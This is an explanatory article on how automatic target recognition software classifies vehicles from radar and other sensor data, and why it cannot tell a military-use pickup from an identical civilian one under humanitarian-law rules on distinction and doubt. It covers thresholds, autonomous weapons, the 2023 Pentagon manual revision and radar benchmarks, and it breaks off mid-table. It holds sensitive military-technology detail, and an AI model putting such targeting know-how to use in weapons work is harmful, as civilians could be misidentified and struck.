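# Recognizing lawful targets when military and civilian objects look the same

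## How does a machine recognize a target?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes, such as "tank", "truck" or "fishing boat". Armed forces use it to sort through surveillance images, guide some missiles and, in certain weapons, trigger an attack without a further human decision. The rule of distinction in international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilian objects and attack only the former. ATR only partly overlaps with this rule, because it classifies objects by their physical traces in sensor data, while an object's legal status can depend on what someone is using it for.

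Two pickup trucks of the same model and color are on the same road. One is carrying fighters toward a front line, and the other is carrying a family out of town. The fighters' truck may well be a lawful target because for now it serves military action, while the family's truck is a civilian object. A drone overhead records both. Can any software tell from the recording which is which? If not, what should a weapon, or the person in charge of it, do?

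### What the sensors measure

A signature is the pattern an object produces in a sensor. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes and interprets IHL, lists what weapon sensors measure: heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals. These are all physical quantities. The list omits use, ownership and intent because no instrument measures them.

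An ordinary camera records reflected light, which shows an object's shape, color, markings and shadow. If the image is sharp enough, it may also show people sitting in the open bed of a truck and what they are holding. The camera needs daylight, smoke and cloud block its view, and the truck's roof hides anyone in the cab. An infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so it works at night and can distinguish a truck that has just been driven from one that has been parked since the day before. Ordinary window glass blocks most of this thermal radiation, so the camera shows how warm the windshield is but very little of the passengers behind it.

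Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground by combining many radar echoes as the aircraft or satellite moves. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, compared it with cameras, thermal imagers and laser scanners. They judged radar an appealing option overall for military use, chiefly because of its range and because it works in darkness and bad weather, including through cloud. However, the equipment is slower and more expensive, and unlike a camera, it reveals its position by transmitting.

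The strongest echoes in a radar image come from features such as corners and flat plates, so the image looks little like a photograph. A common model treats the whole return from a vehicle as the sum of the returns from these "scattering centers". In the version that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf describe, seven parameters define each center: its strength, its two coordinates, its length, its orientation, how its echo varies with frequency (which helps to tell a sphere from a cylinder or a corner) and how it varies with viewing angle. All seven describe the object's geometry and reflectivity. The images also contain little detail. MSTAR, the most popular public collection of military radar images, has a resolution of one foot, so a pickup five and a half meters long spans about 18 resolution cells by 6 or 7.

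Radio receivers measure the frequency, timing and direction of transmissions. This works best against equipment that has to transmit to function. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, finds and attacks radar emitters. A pickup truck with its radios off has no such signature, and one with a mobile phone aboard gives off much the same signal whoever owns the phone.

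Sensors can sometimes detect physical signs of how a vehicle is being used. A machine gun bolted to the truck bed changes the vehicle's shape in a photograph and probably in a radar image too, and software can use that difference to tell it from a civilian truck. Recognition is hard when the military truck has no gun and looks the same as the civilian one.

### From image to report

Lincoln Laboratory, an American research center, produced the classic design for radar ATR in 1993. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the design's three stages. Prescreening quickly scans a large scene and discards the regions that obviously hold no target. Discrimination examines the remaining patches more closely and removes rocks, trees and other clutter bright enough to have passed prescreening. Classification then extracts features from what is left,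 such as the outline or the layout of scattering centers, and assigns the object to a category, a model or even an individual identity. Engineers now usually group the first two stages together as detection. Systems for camera and infrared images differ in their details, but they also have to find an object and name it.

To name an object, the older approach compares it with stored templates and picks the closest. Because a flat image of a vehicle changes as the vehicle turns, the library needs many views of each type; MSTAR holds images taken at one-degree steps around a full circle. Newer systems use neural networks, which learn useful features from large numbers of labeled examples. Both approaches typically produce a score for each class, such as 0.91 for "pickup", 0.06 for "van" and 0.03 for "armored car". These scores may not be accurate probabilities. A network can assign scores of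 0.9 and be right much less often than nine times in ten, especially on images unlike those in its training set.

The software then compares the score with a threshold that someone has chosen. If the score is high enough, the software reports the object's class, location and score. The report may go to an analyst's screen or to a weapon's firing circuit.

Even the most specific output in this sequence is only the name of an object. Zhou and colleagues give the example of using radar to tell a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330, which doesn't establish whether the aircraft is carrying tourists or troops. Engineers could add a class called "pickup in military use" and train a network on it, but the network would still need something in the signature that corresponds to that label.

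### The threshold

Before turning to identical trucks it helps to look at an easier problem, where the targets and the civilian vehicles really do differ. Take some made-up numbers. A road carries 100 armored carriers and 900 civilian trucks, and the software reports a target whenever the score for "armored carrier" reaches 0.8. A confusion matrix sorts the results by what each vehicle was and what the software did:

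| | Reported as a target | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Armored carriers (100)** | 80 | 20 |
| **Civilian trucks (900)** | 18 | 882 |

The software classified 962 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of about 96 percent. But 18 of the 98 vehicles it reported were civilian, or nearly one in five, and that error rate matters more to a person who acts on the reports.

Suppose the commander is unhappy about the 20 missed carriers and has the threshold lowered to 0.5. The software now also reports carriers and civilian trucks that scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Say it reports 95 carriers and 90 trucks in total. That is 15 more carriers than before, but also 72 more trucks, and almost half of all reports are wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would exclude most of the trucks but miss many carriers.

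Zhou and colleagues want high detection rates together with low false-alarm rates. A better sensor or classifier can deliver both because it separates the scores of the two groups more widely. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, and the right trade depends on the consequences of each error. The crew of a ship under missile attack will accept false alarms that would be intolerable on a road full of refugees. Choosing the threshold is therefore a judgment about lives and military need, even when someone makes it by entering a number in a settings file.

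### Who or what picks the vehicle

What a false alarm does in the world depends on the machine around the software.

Some weapons attack whatever matches a target profile, a general description based on what a sensor can measure. *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British organization that scrutinizes weapons, uses the landmine as its simplest case. A typical anti-personnel mine has the profile "weight above 10 kilograms", and an anti-vehicle mine has something like "weight above 150 kilograms". The designers meant to target soldiers and military vehicles, but a child or a farm truck also matches these profiles. Other existing weapons use the heat shape of a vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar return of a missile. The paper argues that any such profile is "only an approximation of intent". A very narrow profile misses real targets, while a crude one includes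 things nobody meant to attack.

In an Article 36 example similar to the two pickups, a weapon homes in on the heat of any vehicle engine. A commander wants to use it against enemy armor in a place where civilians also drive. If the weapon strikes only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are around. The commander therefore has to know everything that fits the weapon's target profile, including objects the designers did not intend. Machine learning makes this harder, because an object that triggers a learned profile by mistake may not resemble the target in any way a person would notice.

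These weapons are autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The ICRC includes mines, some loitering munitions (drones that circle an area and then dive on a target) and the automatic guns that defend ships. It reports that forces now typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that a person still does part of the selecting by choosing a category of target in advance, and the weapon then finds a member of it. With our pickups, a person would have approved "pickup of this model", and the weapon would choose which one to attack.

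Other weapons follow an object that a person has already chosen. Just Security gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition. Earlier versions could pursue a selected target on their own if the data link failed, though an operator flew them for most of the way. In this case, the software only has to track the same object from one image to the next. The operator must decide whether that object is a lawful target before giving up control. But if two identical pickups pass under a bridge and come out in the opposite order, a tracker that relies on appearance may follow the wrong one.

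A decision-support system suggests or ranks targets, and people then decide whether to attack. The system itself applies no force. Sari cites Project Maven, an American program that detects, classifies and tracks objects in video and satellite images, and Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to propose targets. How much people actually decide varies a good deal, and Sari notes that in some cases the software may leave the operator with little to do except confirm its suggestion.

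Official terms do not match these distinctions neatly. The American term for a weapon meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the term covers "fire and forget" missiles and homing munitions that lock on after launch. But a missile that locks on after launch has to find its object with its own seeker, which looks a lot like matching a profile. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. If the formation has scattered by the time a swarm of drones arrives, the definition does not settle whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it, a problem raised in Just Security. The ICRC considers mines autonomous weapons, but the U.S. Department of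 Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) excludes them from the American policy. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating targeting software, which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. It also notes that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the American directive within 90 days.

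For the two pickups, the label matters less than who or what selected this particular truck and what information they had.

### Three sources of uncertainty

A system can be unsure or wrong about an object for three different reasons, and a remedy for one does not help with the others.

The image may be poor. Distance, dust, a tree over the road or a bad viewing angle can hide the features needed to identify the object's class. Radar has other problems, such as a grainy noise called speckle, and an enemy may jam the sensor. In these cases the information exists, but the sensor has not collected enough of it. A second pass, a lower altitude or a different sensor may fix this.

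The object may be unfamiliar to the system because the training images didn't include that type of vehicle or showed it only from other angles, or because the owner has welded a frame onto it. A sharper image won't fix this. Many classifiers can only divide their score among the classes they already have, so one might label a horse trailer "armored carrier" with a score of 0.85 because no other class fits better. This is more dangerous than a blurred image, since the score may be high and give no warning. More varied training data help, and so does a design that can return "unknown".

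Military and civilian objects may also be identical and differ only in use. If one pickup carries fighters and another of the same model carries a family, a network with a perfect image of each, trained on thousands of trucks of that model, might label both "pickup" with a score of 0.99. Both labels would be correct. A confusion matrix by vehicle model would show no errors, but one by lawful target would count the family's pickup as a false alarm. Changing the score threshold wouldn't help. A threshold low enough to report 80 percent of the pickups carrying fighters would also report about 80 percent of those carrying families, and raising it would reduce both percentages at the same rate.

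## When may a civilian-looking vehicle be attacked, and what if there is doubt?

IHL distinguishes the fighters' pickup from the family's by what each truck is doing at the time. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies to wars between states. Under Article 48, the rule of distinction, the parties "shall direct their operations only against military objectives". An attacker therefore needs grounds for counting a particular truck as a military objective, and its resemblance to trucks the enemy uses is not enough.

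### The two-part test

Under Article 52(2), an object is a lawful target only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Schmitt (2026) applies the same conditions to civilian infrastructure in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*.

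The ICRC explains the four routes in its online IHL casebook. Nature is an object's intrinsic character, and a tank or an armored personnel carrier qualifies this way. An object can also qualify by location, meaning where it is. A hill is the usual example, though a bus abandoned across the only road through a mountain pass might qualify too. Use is the object's present function. Purpose is what the attacker reasonably believes the enemy intends to do with it later. An ordinary pickup nearly always has to qualify by use or purpose.

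The casebook also explains why the treaty defines lawful targets abstractly instead of listing them. Almost any object can become a military objective if someone puts it to military use, so the drafters could not draw up a complete list. A list would have been far easier to apply, and it is the kind of rule that recognition software could follow best.

The second condition can rule out an attack even on military equipment. A tank that has been rusting in a field since last year's retreat is military by nature, but destroying it may gain the attacker nothing. The advantage also has to be military, so putting pressure on the enemy's government doesn't count. Some states have declared that they consider the advantage of an attack as a whole. On that view, a force trying to stop a supply convoy need not show that one truck in it mattered on its own. Lawyers still disagree about how strictly to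 interpret "effective" and "definite" in practice.

### One truck before, during and after

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army temporarily requisitions to take soldiers to the front line. Suppose this happens to a builder's truck within one day.

A truck taking cement to a building site is a civilian object. If the attacker learns that the army will collect it later that day, it might already be a military objective by purpose, but the attacker would need evidence of the enemy's plans for this particular truck. The ICRC warns that the signs of such plans are subtle, vary with context and can't be listed in full. A general expectation that the army takes trucks when it needs them would not be enough, because it would make every truck in the country a target.

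At ten the soldiers climb in and the truck sets off for the front. It now contributes to military action, and stopping it would keep troops out of the fighting. *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025), a post on West Point's law-of-war blog Articles of War, reports that Canada's military manual treats civilian vehicles as military objectives if they contain combatants, military equipment or supplies. The attacker must still respect proportionality, which prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If the builder's daughter is sitting in the cab, the attacker must include the likely harm to her in that assessment.

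By one o'clock the soldiers have gotten out and the truck is driving back empty. If it is going to pick up more soldiers, the military use arguably continues. If the army has finished with it, it is a civilian object again. The ICRC considers such a vehicle a military objective only while it is in military use, and says that destroying it at any other time is unlikely to bring a military advantage. Punishing the builder for the morning's trip does not count as a military advantage.

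The truck would look the same in drone footage at eight, ten and one, unless the soldiers were visible at ten. Someone who correctly identified it as a military objective at ten would be wrong three hours later. This is a particular problem for autonomous weapons, because no person looks at the truck between activation and strike. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, so users must make sure in advance that whatever triggers the weapon will be a military objective when the weapon strikes it, allowing for foreseeable changes. This is partly why the ICRC wants states to limit such weapons to objects that are military by nature.

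### The duty to check

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The ICRC's guide to targeting lists verification with other precautions, such as choosing suitable weapons, giving warnings and keeping control during the attack.

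Britain and several other states understand "feasible" to mean what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so what the duty requires varies a great deal. A drone crew with two hours of fuel, watching a pickup far from any fighting, can follow it and see who gets out, while soldiers at a checkpoint with a pickup accelerating toward them have a few seconds. Ground troops can also make checks that aircraft cannot. Arthur van Coller, a South African law professor who compared national military manuals for Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, reports that Nigeria's approach is to stop and search an object of dubious character.

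Verification comes before any question of doubt. Without this duty, a commander could stay free of doubt by not looking.

### Does the doubt rule cover trucks?

Some doubt may remain after every feasible check. If there is doubt whether an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" is being used to make an effective contribution to military action, Article 52(3) requires the parties to presume that it is not. The treaty's examples are all buildings: a place of worship, a house or other dwelling, and a school.

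Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, two law professors at West Point, read the presumption narrowly in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). They argue that it doesn't apply to means of transport, installations or communication facilities, because these are not ordinarily devoted solely to civilian purposes. They add that it covers only doubt about use. Doubt about whether the army plans to take the builder's truck tomorrow is doubt about purpose, so the presumption would not apply.

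The ICRC appears to read "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" more widely. It describes such objects as those that are not military by nature but may become military objectives by use, purpose or location. Requisitioned vehicles and utility trucks fit that description.

The wording allows either reading. The words "such as" show that the three buildings are only examples, but the text doesn't make clear whether "normally dedicated" refers to the individual object or to its type. A pickup that has carried one family and its shopping for ten years seems as dedicated to civilian purposes as the family's house, but the model isn't dedicated to them if armies buy it too. The wider reading better fits a rule meant to protect civilian property, though the narrow one is defensible because the drafters named no vehicles.

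The dispute over Article 52(3) matters less for our two pickups because a separate rule covers people. Article 50(1) requires the parties to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt, with no exception for people in vehicles. An unmodified pickup usually becomes a military objective because of who is in it. If an attacker can't tell whether the four men in the back are fighters, Article 50(1) already requires treating them as civilians, and there may then be no other basis for attacking the truck. The dispute matters more when the doubt is about cargo, as with a closed van that may be carrying either ammunition or furniture.

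It is also uncertain whether the doubt rule is part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. By 2023, 177 states had ratified Additional Protocol I, but the United States had not. The treaties on civil wars contain no general presumption of this kind, so in those conflicts it could come only from custom. The ICRC's guide refers to the presumption under Rules 5 and 10 of the organization's own study of customary law. Nasu and Watts object that the rules themselves don't state the presumption and that the study's commentary is only sympathetic to it. They call its status unsettled. States rarely publish how they choose targets, and when a treaty member does treat a doubtful object as civilian, nobody can tell whether it is following the treaty or custom. According to van Coller, however, the legal scholar Adil Haque has argued that states now widely accept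 the rule.

The United States has accepted almost the same wording in a narrower setting, as a party to Amended Protocol II, a treaty on mines and booby traps that includes the presumption for objects. Anti-vehicle mines are autonomous weapons too, so American forces are already familiar with the idea that the people who deploy such weapons must resolve doubt in favor of civilian objects.

Customary international law prohibits attacks on civilian objects, but there is disagreement about what an attacker should do when unsure whether an object is civilian or military.

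### How much doubt is too much?

In a harder case than a plain pickup, a drone crew sees a truck driving toward the front at dusk with four men in the back and a long object under a tarpaulin. They could be fighters with a rocket launcher or farmers with irrigation pipe. The crew thinks fighters are more likely but isn't sure.

The best-known judicial test comes from the 2003 judgment in which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The judges held that nobody may attack a civilian-type object unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and the information available, that the object is contributing to military action. For attacks on people, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed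 the victim to be a combatant. By this standard, the drone crew could act lawfully on a mistaken belief if that belief was reasonable. But the judges were deciding criminal guilt, so their test identifies conduct bad enough to punish and is a poor guide to what a careful crew should do. The same judgment contains a stricter-sounding line, quoted by van Coller, that people of doubtful status "should be considered to be civilians until further information is available".

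The ICRC asks whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack", given the conditions and restraints of the situation. It considers this test especially demanding for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes. The crew would have to name its indicators. Dusk and a tarpaulin are weak ones, because farmers also drive home in the evening and cover their loads. A report that men had loaded launchers onto a pickup at that farm an hour earlier would be much stronger. The ICRC doesn't specify how many indicators suffice or how strong they must be.

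When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the doubt rule for people in Article 50(1) applies only in cases of "substantial doubt" and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Under that declaration, a slight doubt about the men in the truck would not bar an attack. The crew decides whether its own doubt is slight or substantial. Many people would call a one-in-four chance that the men were farmers substantial, but Britain has given no figure.

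Nasu and Watts place the British statement among other national positions that soften the rule. Australia gives doubtful persons the "benefit of the doubt", and Norway weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Denmark's manual has a section on cases in which its forces do not apply the presumption. A manual on air and missile warfare written by a group of experts drops the word "presumption". It instead requires an attacker who has doubts about a civilian-type object to have reasonable grounds to believe that it "has become and remains a military objective". The words "and remains" matter for a requisitioned truck because they mean an attacker cannot rely on how it was used earlier in the day.

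These differences go back to the negotiations in the 1970s. The American delegation warned that soldiers risking death could not be expected to presume that a doubtful object, as opposed to a person, was civilian. Some negotiators tried and failed to exempt objects in the zone where the two armies meet, so the treaty applies the presumption even there. However, the commentators Bothe, Partsch and Solf observed that troops taking fire from a building are unlikely to have any doubt about its use.

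All these readings permit some attacks under uncertainty, but none permits an attack based on a guess. They differ on cases like the truck with the tarpaulin, where the evidence favors one conclusion, but not strongly.

### The American manual before and after 2023

The U.S. Department of Defense publishes a Law of War Manual for its own forces. The first edition, in 2015, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status for persons or objects. According to the manual, such a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would encourage defenders to mix with civilians, knowing that American troops had to hesitate. The manual did forbid attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

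On July 31, 2023, the Department of Defense reversed its position. Commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. A footnote explains that the presumption does not bring courtroom rules of evidence to the battlefield. *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the general counsel's announcement of the change in Just Security, also points to a new section on feasible precautions to verify targets. The department's press release adds that the law still lets commanders act quickly on good-faith assessments.

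In one respect the American text now protects a pickup more clearly than the treaty does. It covers more than objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, so it clearly includes trucks. It also omits the words "in case of doubt". Nasu and Watts criticize this breadth, saying that it requires soldiers to regard everything around them as civilian until they have shown otherwise, which is more than the treaty's members agreed to.

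Other critics ask what it takes to overcome the presumption. Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, wrote in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that an adviser can't responsibly tell a commander to presume civilian status without saying how much certainty would be enough to attack. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, called the legal changes significant but found that they created confusion about how to implement them. Schmitt, by contrast, welcomed the revision. As van Coller summarizes his view, attackers have to positively conclude that the target is a military objective, but some remaining uncertainty does not permanently rule out an attack.

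A conscientious crew might well reach the same decision about the truck with the tarpaulin under either text. The 2015 text required the crew to have more than speculation. The 2023 text requires them to presume that the truck is protected and ask whether the information indicates otherwise. The difference should be greatest where there is hardly any information, as with the two plain pickups, but the earlier text already forbade an attack on a mere hypothesis. The revision probably matters most for training and for who has to justify their decision, since a crew that wants to fire now has to point to information indicating that the vehicle is a military target.

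The department does not appear to have revised this part of the Manual since 2023. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) cites the December 2016 edition in a footnote but does not suggest that the older text is back in force.

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce and respond to civilian harm. By February 2025, according to the Inspector General, it had mostly completed 7 of the plan's 11 objectives. That month two senior officials proposed major changes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision on them by April 2026. By then, though, parts of the department had ended funding for a civilian-harm database, stopped the steering committee's meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the staff who help commanders apply targeting rules. The Inspector General concluded that the department may not be complying with its civilian-harm policy, which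 federal law requires it to have.

The policy still exists on paper. A June 2026 memorandum, *DTM-26-001* (2026), cites it. The memorandum was issued by the Department of War, as the administration now also calls the Defense Department. In *From Promise to Peril*, Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) write that staff had been cut by about two-thirds by the end of fiscal year 2025 and that the administration has replaced human analysts with AI assessments. They also cite a CNN report that understaffing on civilian-harm teams probably contributed to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. CNN's sources were anonymous, and the Pentagon had not published its investigation by then.

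Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticizes Hegseth for replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolishing "civilian environment teams", which were meant to limit harm to civilians during operations. In May, Defense One (2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered a review of military legal services. He said it was meant to support effective legal advice, but current and former military lawyers were skeptical. By August there were signs that the civilian-protection program might be partly restored, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

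None of this changes the legal test for attacking a pickup, but it may well affect how often someone checks whether the pickup is a lawful target. The presumption of civilian status yields to "information available at the time," so how well it protects civilians depends on the quality of that information. The Pentagon has cut back the staff whose job was to improve that information.

### Why there is no percentage

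No treaty sets a level of certainty, such as 80 or 95 percent, that an attacker must reach. One reason is that the stakes vary. A threshold low enough for a truck that may be carrying a bomb toward a crowded barracks would be too low for a truck that may be carrying rations. The British targeting lawyer William Boothby, whom Nasu and Watts quote, thinks that an object's dubious character may justify attacking it to stop a surprise attack, but may not in other contexts.

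Another reason is that attackers seldom have a probability to compare with the figure. They have, for example, a blurry video, an informant of uncertain loyalty and a report from yesterday. One officer could turn these into "85 percent", but another might say 60, and neither could prove the other wrong. A recognition system's score of 0.99 for "pickup" doesn't help, because it doesn't measure how likely the pickup is to be a lawful target.

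There may also be a diplomatic reason. If states agreed on 90 percent, they would be openly accepting that one in ten of the vehicles they destroyed at that level of certainty would be civilian. It is easier for them to sign a treaty that says "in case of doubt".

Critics of the American revision reasonably reply that if a presumption can be overcome, some amount of evidence must be enough to overcome it, and that leaving the amount unstated lets each commander choose it privately. The law professor Geoffrey Corn thinks this omission has undermined the value of the presumption. Van Coller disagrees, arguing that information in war is often too limited and unreliable for a fixed, quantifiable threshold to be realistic. Van Coller would tell soldiers simply to "treat" a doubtful object as civilian while they continue to assess it in good faith. The ICRC goes further and rejects coding numerical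 values for a person's status into a weapon's target profile, because it regards classifying people and objects as a judgment about context and values that is hard to reduce to a formula.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Corn and Cox want a stated degree of certainty, which could be a phrase instead of a number, like the "beyond reasonable doubt" standard that courts use. The Pentagon already has such a standard for use after an attack. As Thompson and colleagues describe it, the Pentagon's 2023 civilian-harm policy has officials decide whether civilians were harmed by asking whether it is "more likely than not". A verbal standard for use before an attack therefore seems possible in principle, although states would have trouble agreeing on one. A percentage that holds for every truck in every war does not seem possible, mainly because the stakes vary. A commander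 may still have to set a figure for one system on one mission, without a legal rule that specifies it.

### What the side using the vehicles owes

So far the duties have all been the attacker's. The other side has duties as well, though fewer than one might expect.

Articles of War gives the example of soldiers who find a civilian van during a street battle and drive it to a better position. Their use of the van makes it a military objective. This does not break any targeting rule, and the Pentagon's manual explicitly states that the law does not forbid such a conversion. No party may use civilians to shield its forces, but there is no equivalent ban on using civilian objects as shields. Some objects do have special protection, so an army may not normally move its troops in an ambulance.

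Article 44 of Additional Protocol I requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they are attacking or preparing to attack. Where the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, they must at least carry their weapons openly during the engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for it. This duty applies to people, and no general treaty rule requires armies to mark their trucks, though they must mark warships and military aircraft. Soldiers in full uniform inside an unmarked pickup may therefore be complying with the law, even though a drone operator overhead can see only the roof.

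Article 58 requires each side, to the maximum extent feasible, to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives and to avoid placing military objectives in densely populated areas. An army that has requisitioned pickups should therefore not park them among the cars outside a hospital, or send them down a road full of refugees if there is another way. These are duties to try, and they don't prohibit using the pickups.

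The strictest limit is the ban on perfidy in Article 37. Perfidy means inviting the enemy to trust that international law protects someone or something, with the intent to betray that trust. The treaty forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. Fighters who dress as a family, drive up to a checkpoint, wave and open fire would be a clear case. Ruses of war, such as camouflage and decoys, have been lawful since at least the 1907 Hague Regulations, which Articles of War's *I Spy* (2025) quotes. The soldiers in the van are probably acting lawfully as long as they only want to get across town unnoticed.

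### The drones in the trucks

Ukraine tested these limits on June 1, 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web. According to Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), Ukrainian intelligence reported using 117 drones against several airbases deep inside Russia, and Ukraine says it damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. The drones had travelled close to the bases on ordinary cargo trucks, hidden in the roofs of wooden cabins that looked like standard freight. The drivers were reportedly Russian civilians who did not know what they were carrying. At fuel stations and roadside stops, the roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out, and the trucks blew up afterward.

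The aircraft and bases were military by nature, so they raise little difficulty as targets. The trucks had become military objectives too. A Russian commander who learned what was in them could lawfully have attacked them, subject to proportionality, though the presence of unwitting drivers would have made proportionality harder to judge. Articles of War notes that the drivers' role raises a separate question about human shields.

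On the reported facts, the case for perfidy looks weak, mostly because the drones were sent to destroy parked aircraft, while Article 37 covers killing, injuring and capturing people. The strongest argument for perfidy is that Ukraine almost certainly chose the trucks because Russian guards would take them for civilian ones. If the attack also killed or injured personnel, lawyers would have to decide whether disguising a vehicle counts as claiming legal protection or only as avoiding attention. Articles of War leaves the matter open but cites scholars who think that deceptive use of civilian objects can fall entirely outside the ban.

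The article argues more broadly that the law is surprisingly tolerant of armies using civilian-looking vehicles. If so, an army can obey every rule about its own conduct and still use many trucks that nobody can identify from the air, so recognition systems can't rely on the law to keep military and civilian vehicles looking different.

### Other people's trucks

After June 1, Russian guards had good reason to suspect any cargo truck near an airfield. They could close roads and search trailers, but they could not lawfully destroy cargo trucks on sight, because Ukraine's use of its trucks had not changed how other people were using theirs.

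The test in Article 52(2) applies to each object separately and at the time of the attack. The ICRC therefore rejects sweeping or anticipatory classification of objects as military objectives, except to some extent for those that are military by nature. Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, violations by one side do not cancel the other's obligations, so an attacker whose enemy uses civilians as shields must still take all the required precautions to protect them.

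An attacker may still consider the enemy's habits. Suppose 100 pickups use a valley road each day and 5 of them carry fighters. Later the fighters come to rely on pickups, and 30 of the 100 carry them. An attacker who struck a pickup at random would now hit a civilian one 70% of the time, down from 95%. That change is evidence, and combined with a report about a particular truck, it may turn a guess into a reasonable belief. But it applies equally to all 100 trucks, and 70 of them are still civilian objects with civilians inside.

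The 2015 American manual raises the concern that protecting doubtful vehicles rewards the side that hides among them, and it probably does to some extent. But if the protection were lifted, most of the harm would fall on the other 70 drivers, who didn't choose what the fighters drive and can't make their own trucks look any different.

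## How well do machines tell apart vehicles that do differ?

A tank and a farm truck differ in shape, size and heat, and recognition software can use those differences. Software that reliably told the two apart might let a force attack the tanks and spare the trucks, even if it couldn't distinguish a military pickup from an identical civilian one. On the best-known public test, networks name the vehicle correctly about 99% of the time. But they keep much of that accuracy when researchers remove the vehicle from the picture, and accuracy drops sharply when the ground, the viewing angle or the distance changes.

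### Two radar benchmarks

The U.S. Air Force's research laboratory, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratory produced MSTAR, the public collection of military radar images, in 1995 and 1996. The usual version has ten types of vehicle: two tanks, four armored carriers and scout cars, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Each stands in the middle of its image on open grass. In the standard test, researchers train a network on images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees, so the test views are almost the same as the training views.

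According to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), more than half of all studies in radar recognition still rely on the MSTAR dataset, although the best networks have little room left to improve on it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* that several methods exceed 99% accuracy, but still judged vehicle recognition in practice "far from being solved".

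Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR as a replacement for MSTAR. It covers 40 models of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses, trucks and a few special vehicles. A drone recorded them in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on sandstone and on bare soil, at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The resolution is at least twice as fine as MSTAR's. When the team trained networks on a random 70% of the images and tested them on the rest, the best network scored 96.4%.

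Other ways of dividing the images gave very different results. A network trained on one radar frequency band and tested on another still reached 89.2%. But when the training images showed each vehicle from only a sixth of the directions around it, no network scored above 29.0% on the remaining directions. The side of a truck presents different corners and plates to the radar than the front does.

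One of the tests pools both collections, putting the 40 civilian models beside MSTAR's ten vehicles. The best network scored 85.2%. This score doesn't directly measure how well the network tells military vehicles from civilian ones, because the collections came from different radars, decades and continents. A network could separate the two sets without using the vehicles at all.

### With the vehicle removed

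Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, measured how much of these scores depends on the vehicle. Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network, separately on different versions of the same pictures. One version was the whole image. Another had a black square over the vehicle, so only the ground around it was visible. A third showed only the area inside that square, with everything else black. Shaya tested each network on pictures masked in the same way as its training pictures, ran everything three times from different random starting points, and averaged the results.

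| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole image** | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
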